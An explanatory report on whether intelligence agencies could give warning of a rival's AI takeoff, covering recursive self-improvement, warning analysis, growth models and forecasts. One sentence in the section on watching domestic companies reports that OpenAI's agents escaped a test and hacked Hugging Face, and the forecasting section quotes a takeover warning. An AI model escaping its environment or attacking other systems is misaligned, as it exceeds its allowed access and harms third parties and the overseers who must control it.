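# Could intelligence agencies detect a sudden AI takeoff in a rival's project?

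## What a takeoff is and what it means to warn of one

An AI takeoff is a period in which progress in artificial intelligence speeds up sharply because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. A government that feared a takeoff in a rival country's project would expect its intelligence agencies to warn it early, ideally weeks or months before the takeoff began. The question of whether they could was hypothetical for a long time.

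The question became practical in 2026, when AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. At Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, their share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The paper, published in September, has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They expect AI systems to automate most AI research, and possibly all of it, within a few years, and they caution that once an intelligence explosion begins "the window for action may close". They also fear that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, a prospect that might tempt its rivals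 to act preemptively.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined their case in August and found real but uncertain evidence that the companies are moving rapidly toward fully automating their research. It concluded that any acceleration could come quickly and with limited warning.

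### The feedback loop and its two routes

The extreme form of a takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which advances that would have taken years arrive in months or less. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) quotes his argument that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design an even better one. This feedback loop is usually called recursive self-improvement.

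The loop would probably run through a large AI workforce more than through one brilliant machine. An AI system that takes on research tasks adds labour to the company that owns it. That labour finds better algorithms and training methods, which let the next system take on more tasks, or do them faster and more cheaply. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer has enough compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems) for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

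Automation on that scale would not guarantee a takeoff. The difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the research workforce. Economists express the balance between the two as a single number, the returns to research effort. IFP acknowledges that full automation might only keep progress on its present trend. An agency could therefore report correctly that a rival laboratory had automated its research and still be wrong about whether a takeoff would follow.

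How much an outsider could see depends heavily on the route the takeoff follows. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops by what the AI systems improve. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, data and training methods. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months; refining an existing model takes much less time. In the chip-technology loop, AI systems design better chips, which factories then need many months to produce in quantity. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories, each of which takes years. Both hardware loops require large-scale physical production, whereas a software takeoff could run in existing data centres on chips their owner already has.

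Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first, since the work is entirely digital and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows. That order makes detection harder for a foreign intelligence service, because the software route leaves the least to photograph. They also think a software explosion would most likely begin in the United States, whereas an explosion that needed factories and robots might heavily involve China and the Gulf states. If they are right, Beijing would find a rival's takeoff harder to detect than Washington would, though Chinese developers are pursuing the software route too.

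### Warning as a craft

Intelligence services have long tried to warn of surprise attacks, and Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) describes how they do it. Grabo specialised in warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, and the book condenses a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s. She separates strategic from tactical warning. Strategic warning is a long-range judgment, sometimes possible weeks or months ahead, that an adversary will probably attack, with no claim about the date. Tactical warning is short-range notice that forces are already moving toward their target. American agencies have used warning terms inconsistently, as Proctor (2023) complains in *(Re)defining Warning*, but the distinction applies well to an AI takeoff. A government might learn that a takeoff is likely in a rival's project within the year without learning which month it will start.

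Analysts list indicators in advance and then watch for them. Grabo defines an indicator as a step that the adversary should or may take in preparing for war. More generally, it is any observable fact that is more likely if the event is coming than if it is not. American agencies began compiling lists of indicators in about 1948 and could draw on a long record of how armies prepare to fight. Nobody has a comparable record for takeoffs, so a list of indicators for one has to come largely from theory.

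Analysts ultimately deliver a probability, which nobody can confirm until it is too late to matter. They can err by failing to warn of a real event (a miss) or by warning of one that was not coming (a false alarm). Grabo's cases show how false alarms lead to misses. For at least a year before North Korea attacked the South in June 1950, reports arriving about once a month predicted an attack. Analysts gave the one predicting a June attack no more credence than the others. In 1939 and 1940, a senior officer in German counterintelligence told the Dutch nearly every date that Hitler set for invading them; by one account, Hitler postponed the offensive in the West 29 times. The Dutch ignored the last warning, which was correct. The earlier warnings are hard to classify as false alarms, because the plans were real when the source reported them. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) challenges the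 general practice of sorting warnings into successes and failures.

Grabo thought that analysts have a good chance of judging correctly whether an adversary is preparing to attack. She had less confidence in their judgments about whether the preparations are complete, and the least in their predictions of the date. In one set of 162 planned attacks that she cites, about 44% came late and 5% came early. Detecting a takeoff weeks ahead largely means predicting its timing, which is what warning analysts do worst.

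Warning of a takeoff poses a further difficulty that her cases did not. The German officer could pass on dates because Hitler had set them, but a takeoff depends partly on facts about the technology that the rival developer may not know either. Even a spy who copied every plan in the chief scientist's office might not find a date.

### Four things an agency might detect

"Detecting a takeoff" could mean learning that a rival is able to start one, that it has decided to, that a takeoff has begun, or that one is well under way. The evidence differs for each, as does the time left once an agency has that evidence.

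The ability consists of AI systems that can do most research work and enough compute to run them in large numbers. Much of the evidence is public, in data centres, released models and published research, and it may accumulate over a year or more, which gives agencies more time than any other target does. But a government can learn little about what will happen from a warning about ability. Grabo held that an extraordinary military buildup is often the best single sign of intent, because states do not ordinarily pay for such forces without expecting to use them. AI companies buy chips to serve paying customers, so their purchases are much weaker evidence of intent. An agency that warned on ability alone would soon be warning about every leading developer constantly.

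AI developers declare their ambition to automate AI research so often that these declarations are useless as an indicator of the decision to do it. IFP cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research would be fully automated by 2028. In China, Luo Fuli, the lead developer of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told policymakers and investors in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". An agency would need to detect a more specific decision, such as an instruction to hand the research programme over to AI systems or to move compute from customers to internal research. A spy or an intercept could pick up traces of it in meetings, budgets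 and messages, which might give weeks or months of notice.

There may also be no such moment. In March 2026, AI systems did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, and by August they did 26%, Chan and colleagues report. A rise like that can come from many small choices by individual researchers.

Onset is when AI-driven research begins to speed progress up sharply. To detect it, Chan and colleagues would measure the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of AI progress, for instance in algorithmic efficiency. Much of this data exists only inside the companies, and even an agency that obtained it would have no agreed threshold for onset. Chan and colleagues concede in an endnote that defining an intelligence explosion precisely enough to measure is "tricky", and they leave it to future work. Davidson and colleagues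 call any threshold of speed fairly arbitrary.

Davidson and colleagues define the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress by comparing how much progress would speed up with 1% more human researchers and with 1% more AI researchers. The shift begins when the AI effect exceeds a tenth of the human effect and ends when it exceeds nine tenths. They admit that these cut-offs are arbitrary, and they think the shift could take anything from months to decades. Chan and colleagues borrow a different test from the economist Tom Cunningham and his coauthors: whether AI systems could keep progress accelerating with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. A company would struggle to apply either test to itself, let alone to a competitor abroad.

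Simpler measures already conflict. IFP points out that in August 2026, Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had set a new, higher trend in capability, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup. An agency that had not settled on a working definition of a takeoff beforehand could spend the available weeks arguing over whether one had occurred.

The clearest evidence of a takeoff would be abrupt jumps in what a country's models or hackers can do, which would appear once the takeoff was well under way. These jumps could stay hidden for a while, because companies use new systems internally first and might hold the best ones back. A government that saw them when they surfaced might still have time to harden its own networks. It would need earlier notice to threaten to sabotage the rival's project, which is the basis of a proposed form of deterrence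 called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

### Who watches whom

Washington and Beijing have the most reason to look for a takeoff, and each already follows the other's AI industry. CIA director John Ratcliffe said in June 2026 that tracking emerging technology had been his top priority since he took office, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Giám đốc CIA ví AI tiên tiến như “vũ khí hạt nhân”*. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reported that American officials have evidence that groups with ties to China have tried to steal or copy leading US models. IFP wants American agencies to produce indicator-based analysis of when Chinese AI development poses imminent risks, which implies that it does not think they do this well enough yet.

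Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing is watching runaway AI incidents in the United States very closely. It is less clear that Beijing is watching for a takeoff. In a September 2026 article, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. He considered their skill at finding software flaws a grave risk to China's critical infrastructure. The Los Angeles Times presented the article as a warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. But Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر* noted that Chen did not discuss existential dangers or the case for slowing down, which suggests that his ministry is worried mainly about hacking.

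That may be changing. Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* that the pace of AI development through automation was one reason the technology had become a higher priority for the government. In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, carried a warning that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", as jacquesthibs recounts.

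Governments also watch companies at home, where they can use the law as well as spies. In October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter raises the question of whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such notices would not show directly that research was accelerating. Laws in California and New York already require developers to publish their safety frameworks, but IFP finds that neither requires disclosures specific to automated research. Companies can also report only what they know. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face.

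## How much time a takeoff would leave

A warning helps only if a government still has time to respond, so its value depends on how fast a takeoff is. In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues use a short growth model to estimate that speed and, roughly, how many months would pass between a noticeable speed-up and an extreme one.

### The growth model

The model tracks software quality, written A, which covers both how efficiently AI systems use computing power and how capable they are. One equation describes its growth:

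dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate at which software quality improves, and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the percentage rate of progress for a workforce of fixed size halves each time software quality doubles.

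While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, AI systems supply the labour, and Chan and colleagues assume that E then rises in proportion to A. For example, software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because new ideas are scarcer. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, while each doubling takes longer than the one before if r is below 1.

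Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The second doubling takes about 3.4 months, and the ninth takes 16 days. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today.

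The earlier part of the curve matters more for warning. Under the same equation, progress reaches twice today's pace after about 9.5 months and ten times today's pace about seven and a half months later. An agency that recognised the takeoff only when the pace had tripled would have 4.4 months before the tenfold point, and one that recognised it only at five times today's pace would have less than two. The equation breaks down soon after the tenfold point, since it predicts infinitely fast progress after 19 months.

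All these times scale with the length of the first doubling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of software progress that include a threefold and a tenfold gain per year. At the slower rate, the tenfold pace would arrive 29 months after full automation, and at the faster rate it would arrive after 14 months.

The model also assumes that progress is still at today's pace when AI systems take over the research. A 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, predicts that the pace would jump at that point, because the AI workforce would be so much larger than the human one. If the pace tripled at once, the model's entire first year would disappear, and progress would reach ten times today's pace 4.4 months after automation.

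### How fragile the timing is

The values of λ and β come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares growth in published papers, a stand-in for research labour, with estimates of software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are very wide. The interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) extend below 1, so neither rules out a takeoff that fades.

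The table applies the model to values from across these ranges, with β and the first doubling unchanged.

| Returns to research effort (r) | Months until the pace doubles | Months until it is tenfold | Months in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | never | never | – |
| 1.07 | 47 | 85 | 38 |
| 1.2 | 17 | 31 | 14 |
| 1.39 | 9.5 | 17.1 | 7.6 |
| 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| 3.21 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 2.3 |

Across the language-model interval alone, the time it takes to go from a doubled pace to a tenfold pace ranges from about ten weeks to more than three years. At 0.73, each doubling takes about 21% longer than the last. Automation might still bring a one-off jump in that case, but the gains would fade.

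The central estimate also uses an odd value for λ. The average of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cap λ at 1 in their version of the equation, because people who work on the same problems at the same time get in each other's way. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the pace reaches tenfold after 23 months, and the gap between a doubled and a tenfold pace grows to ten months.

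The estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. Developers' stocks of chips grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to research labour may have come from extra computing power, which would make r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill instead used OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power since late 2022, and their inputs imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

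### What could slow a takeoff down

Chan and colleagues list several frictions on a takeoff. The growth model includes only one of them, diminishing returns, through β.

Compute is the best-studied of these. Researchers need it to run experiments, and in a takeoff driven by software alone the stock of chips would stay roughly fixed. Whitfill and Wu asked whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace one input with another when relative prices change. If it is above 1, a growing AI workforce could keep progress accelerating on fixed compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute eventually limits what the workforce can do.

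Their two versions of the model give opposite results. The elasticity came out at 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which makes an explosion look possible, but at −0.10 when they counted experiments near the scale of the largest current models. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive.

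Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests that research used far more compute than training. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is no public evidence that it did.

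In the intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, extra labour always helps but by less. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. If so, their estimates of r fall to a third of their original values, and every central estimate is well below 1. This is the most direct quantitative argument against a takeoff driven by software alone.

Even if a shortage of chips limits the pace of software progress, that limit could be high enough to be dangerous. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which unlimited superhuman AI labour using today's compute would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. The pace could pass ten times today's long before reaching that limit.

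A shortage of data may slow some abilities more than others. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, new internet data will probably be too scarce to keep AI improving even at its present speed. In mathematics and coding, developers get round the shortage by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. This method suits AI research well, because an AI system can quickly test whether a change helps, but it suits biology less, because laboratory experiments are slow and costly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration possible, in which AI systems improve rapidly at optimising algorithms while most other abilities lag. In that case, governments would have longer to prepare for most of the consequences, though probably not for hacking, which depends heavily on coding.

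Research tasks that are hard to automate could slow down all the others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which advances in one raise productivity in the others and higher output pays for more research. In this model, such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Chan and colleagues' simpler equation reaches the same point in 19 months. There is little evidence for choosing between the two estimates, because nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

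Uneven automation could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. For example, if a piece of code uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, AI systems could quickly double its efficiency but couldn't improve it any further after that. The early months of a spurt would look much like those of a takeoff, so spurts are a likely source of false alarms.

### The time between rounds of research

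The growth model ignores the time a frontier training run takes, which can be three months or more. A run that began in the model's seventeenth month would still be going when the equation predicted infinitely fast progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that researchers have neglected this delay, and calls the time taken by one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. Ord proves that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however large the gain from each trip.

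Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. Progress would then accelerate while machines replaced people in the loop, settle at a new and much faster exponential rate, and later level off. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit using a reproduction number whose threshold for self-amplification, like that of r, is 1. With a reproduction number of 1.4 and a three-month development cycle, a small gain in capability could not double through the loop in under about six months, however many AI researchers a developer ran.

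Some loops are much shorter than a training run. Developers can keep refining an existing model, and better algorithms let a new model reach a given level with less training. Forethought considers these workarounds plausible, while Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far they can go. How far they go matters a great deal for warning, because a three-month cycle would give an agency time to study each new generation of models before the next one arrived.

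Even a guaranteed minimum length would not make a takeoff safe. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

### How close current systems are

Feedback could sustain itself before AI systems do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how close current systems are to self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs. Under their condition, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the returns to research effort, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to better algorithms.

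They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They set the returns to research effort at about 1 and the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5. A one-point rise in the index must then increase research productivity by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). They estimate from the speed-ups that AI engineers report that the actual increase has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and has been rising lately.

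The gap between 9% and 15% depends on setting r at 1. With the 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use, the same formula gives a threshold of about 11%. With 1.9, the highest of the central estimates, the threshold is 8%, which current systems have already passed. However, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples each year, while noting OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than they assume, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

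In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The evidence is also narrow, because Parker Whitfill is an author of this paper, the main estimates of r and the study of compute.

Crossing the threshold would probably go unnoticed at first. In Burtsev's model, amplification starts at zero and strengthens smoothly, so its early stage resembles ordinary progress. Extra chips or staff can also produce rapid progress without self-amplification. When laboratories learn from each other's advances, they can cross the threshold as a group even if none would cross it alone, so an agency with perfect figures for one rival project could still miss a takeoff in the industry around it.

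Ord doubts that measurement can establish, even in principle, whether growth will explode. That depends on how the feedback behaves at levels of capability that no system has reached, so results from a limited period are evidence but cannot confirm or rule out an explosion.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) replace the smooth curve with ideas that arrive at random. Even with every parameter known, the possible percentage error in an estimate of the time remaining does not shrink to zero as the explosion approaches. Roughly speaking, if an estimate of ten months could be off by half, so could a later estimate of ten weeks. They also find that when the growth exponent may lie close to its critical value, the average waiting time is infinite. An agency would do better to give leaders a range of dates than an average.

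### Which speeds leave room for a warning

If r is below about 1.1, governments do not need short-range warning. The pace of progress would take nearly three years or longer to double, so yearly assessments based largely on public evidence would be enough to detect the change. They would also be enough if a shortage of compute held r below 1, unless automation itself caused a large jump.

Short-range warning is most useful when r is between about 1.2 and 1.9, which leaves roughly four to 14 months between a doubled and a tenfold pace. Governments could negotiate or pass laws in 14 months, but in four they could do little more than carry out plans they had already made. If r is 1.39, software quality takes more than two months to double once the pace has doubled. An agency that waited for that doubling to confirm the change would have a little over five months left, minus its own delays.

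Above that range, a warning based on observed acceleration comes too late for most purposes. At an r of 3.21, the pace of progress would go from double to tenfold in about ten weeks. If automation suddenly made progress five times faster, less than two months would remain before the pace reached tenfold, at the central estimate of r. A jump straight to a tenfold pace would leave no interval. In these cases, a useful warning would have to come before the acceleration began, from evidence that a rival was about to automate its research.

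## Forecasting the onset within weeks or months

Without a source inside a rival's project, a forecaster has to estimate the onset of a takeoff from public trends, expert opinion and models of the research process. These can support a judgment such as "probably within three years", but are much less reliable for one such as "within 90 days", largely because of the arithmetic involved.

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that a takeoff will begin within two years, which makes two years the median forecast. Suppose also that the hazard rate, the chance that a takeoff begins in the next short period if it has not begun already, stays constant. The rate is then the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 24 months, or about 2.9% a month. This compounds to a 2.8% chance that a takeoff begins within one month, 8.3% within three months and 65% within three years. The table repeats the calculation for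 other medians.

| Median time to onset | Chance in the next month | Chance in the next three months | Chance in the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11% | 29% | 98% |
| 1 year | 5.6% | 16% | 88% |
| 2 years | 2.8% | 8.3% | 65% |
| 4 years | 1.4% | 4.2% | 41% |

The three-year forecast is useful even with large mistakes. A forecaster who puts the median time to onset at two years when it should be one gives a 65% chance of onset within three years instead of 88%, and a government would prepare in either case. The same mistake halves the three-month probability. A training run that finishes two months late hardly affects the three-year forecast, but it can push the onset out of a 90-day window.

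In every row of the table, "not in the next three months" is also the better bet. An analyst could repeat that forecast every quarter and be wrong only in the quarter when the takeoff began. A forecaster who started from a two-year median would need evidence strong enough to raise the hazard eightfold to give even odds of a takeoff within three months.

### Extending a trend

The best-known trend in AI capability is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure in 2025, put its doubling time at about seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a revised set of tasks. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.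 The new tasks account for some of the recent speedup, since the old set gave 165 and 109 days for the same two periods.

The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time used. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. Reaching a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, would take five more doublings. Those take 14 months at the fastest of the three rates and 32 months at the slowest, which puts the milestone between early 2027 and mid-2028. The measurement is also imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about two doublings, or six months of progress even at the fastest rate.

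Past data also doesn't establish how the trend will continue. *METR Time Horizons* gives three scenarios based on METR's data: time horizons double every seven months (growing about 3.3 times a year), they double every three and a half months (about ten times a year), or growth slows back to the seven-month pace by the end of 2026.

The measure also becomes less reliable as AI systems improve. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models and publishes results only for models that are already public. Horizons also vary enormously with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a horizon of years to decades for the end of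 2026 on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check.

A forecaster would still have to know how long the horizon must be for a takeoff to start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model converts horizons into dates, has to assume how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this assumption alone can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

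METR's alternative model doesn't use time horizons and has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It multiplies computing power by software efficiency to get "effective compute". As effective compute grows, the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do (f) rises along an S-shaped curve. People do the remaining tasks, which limits the speed of research, so the same staff can do research 1/(1−f) times as fast, which is twice as fast when f is 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. In the median simulation, f passes 99% in 2032. Three of the model's assumptions are deliberately conservative, including that f never reaches 100%.

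The model is a reasonable way to think about the next decade, but it is of little use for forecasting an onset in the next quarter because its curve rises smoothly, with no point that marks one. The ranges for its inputs, which METR describes as educated guesses, are also wide. In the model, effective compute has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise f from 50% to 73%, which takes seven to 20 months at the initial growth rates. METR would like to test the model on past data but thinks this is probably impossible, because AI systems did so little AI research before 2025.

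Extrapolation is no easier with data from closer to the event. The share of largely unsupervised AI work at Anthropic rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If it follows an S-shaped curve, it will pass 90% around the end of 2026. If it keeps rising by five percentage points a month, it will get there in September 2027. Two data points are too few to show which curve is right, and the choice moves the date by eight months. Benjamin Todd, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data to a date between the two. He forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

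### Asking the experts

Experts can consider factors that trend curves don't capture, such as whether AI systems will have original ideas, but they disagree widely. Twenty-five leading researchers from AI companies and universities, interviewed in August and September 2025, agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed on basic questions of timing. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were.

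In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028, though he did not expect it in 2026. He relied mainly on public evidence, especially how quickly AI systems have mastered the separate tasks that make up AI research. For example, on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, Anthropic's best result rose from a 2.9-fold speedup to a 52-fold speedup between May 2025 and April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

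Clark concedes that AI systems cannot yet invent radically new ideas. Clark's forecast depends on the claim that AI research seldom needs them, because most progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing whatever breaks. Someone who thinks rare insights matter more could accept all of Clark's evidence and still expect a much later date.

Redwood Research puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about half Clark's figure. It had recently raised its estimate from around 15%, and it describes its guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they might change on further thought.

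Neither forecast included a figure for the coming months, but if the chance of onset is spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, Clark's 60% implies about 11% for the first three months of 2027, and Redwood's 30% implies about 4%. Both forecasters would therefore expect no onset in that quarter, and its absence would provide very little evidence about which forecast is right.

Many experts moved their forecasts earlier in November 2026, just after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had investigated for 11 weeks with access to the company's internal data. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

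Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected an AI system able to take over all AI research around 2030. After the METR report, Lifland's median estimate was 2027, as thezvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said that AI systems might be in a position to take over within six to 12 months, and called for a pause. The defence press covered the revisions within two weeks, with Croxton (2026) reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

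Others revised their forecasts less. thezvi still put the probability of full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought many people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

A single report on one company moved an experienced forecaster's median by about three years. If the hazard rate is constant, shortening the median from four years to one raises the chance of a takeoff in the next three months from about 4% to 16%. A government might reasonably finish its contingency plans quickly in response, but there would still be about an 84% chance of no takeoff in those three months.

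### Scenarios and their moving dates

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of an intelligence explosion that it published in April 2025. A scenario has an advantage over a predicted date alone because readers can compare it with events as they happen.

The forecasters' dates have since moved both later and earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thought 2027 was the most likely year for an intelligence explosion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that his median had already slipped to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, and that his co-authors' medians were later still. In December 2025 a new model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put fully automated coding three to five years later than the previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated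 coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026 all the project's forecasters thought that AI systems able to do all AI research would probably arrive in 2027.

Some of the movement came from how newspapers reported the forecasts. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years, with superintelligence now expected in 2034. A summary on Longterm Wiki reports the forecasters' complaint that newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the new median. The two can differ by years for the same forecaster, because a small chance of a very late date makes the median later without changing the most likely year. An intelligence agency that briefs leaders on expert forecasts could easily make the same mistake.

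The rest was real, and it shows how precise such models are. In November the project judged that AI-driven acceleration was running five months ahead of the 2027 scenario, if METR's estimates were right. An error of five months over a year and a half is good for a forecast of this sort, and the scenario got the sequence of events broadly right, but five months is longer than an entire 90-day warning period.

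### Many forecasters, few sources

Many of the forecasts available by late 2026 that pointed to a takeoff within a few years share evidence, so a government that treated each as separate confirmation would have counted the same evidence more than once. Clark relies on METR's time horizons, as did the AI Futures Project's original model. METR's model started as a simplification of that one and took its parameter values partly from other forecasting models. IFP cites both the time horizons and METR's 2032 forecast in its assessment.

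If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of their errors has a correlation of ρ (rho), a standard formula shows that their average is worth only n/(1+(n−1)ρ) independent opinions. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, 25 forecasters are worth 1.9 independent opinions, and the total stays below two however many are added.

Forecasters who rely on the same data also have the same blind spots. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released, three of which had finished training between July and October. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating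 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The gap is likely to widen. Of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of their most advanced coding and research systems for internal use. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that outsiders and policymakers struggle to get a good sense of how fast AI is progressing (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

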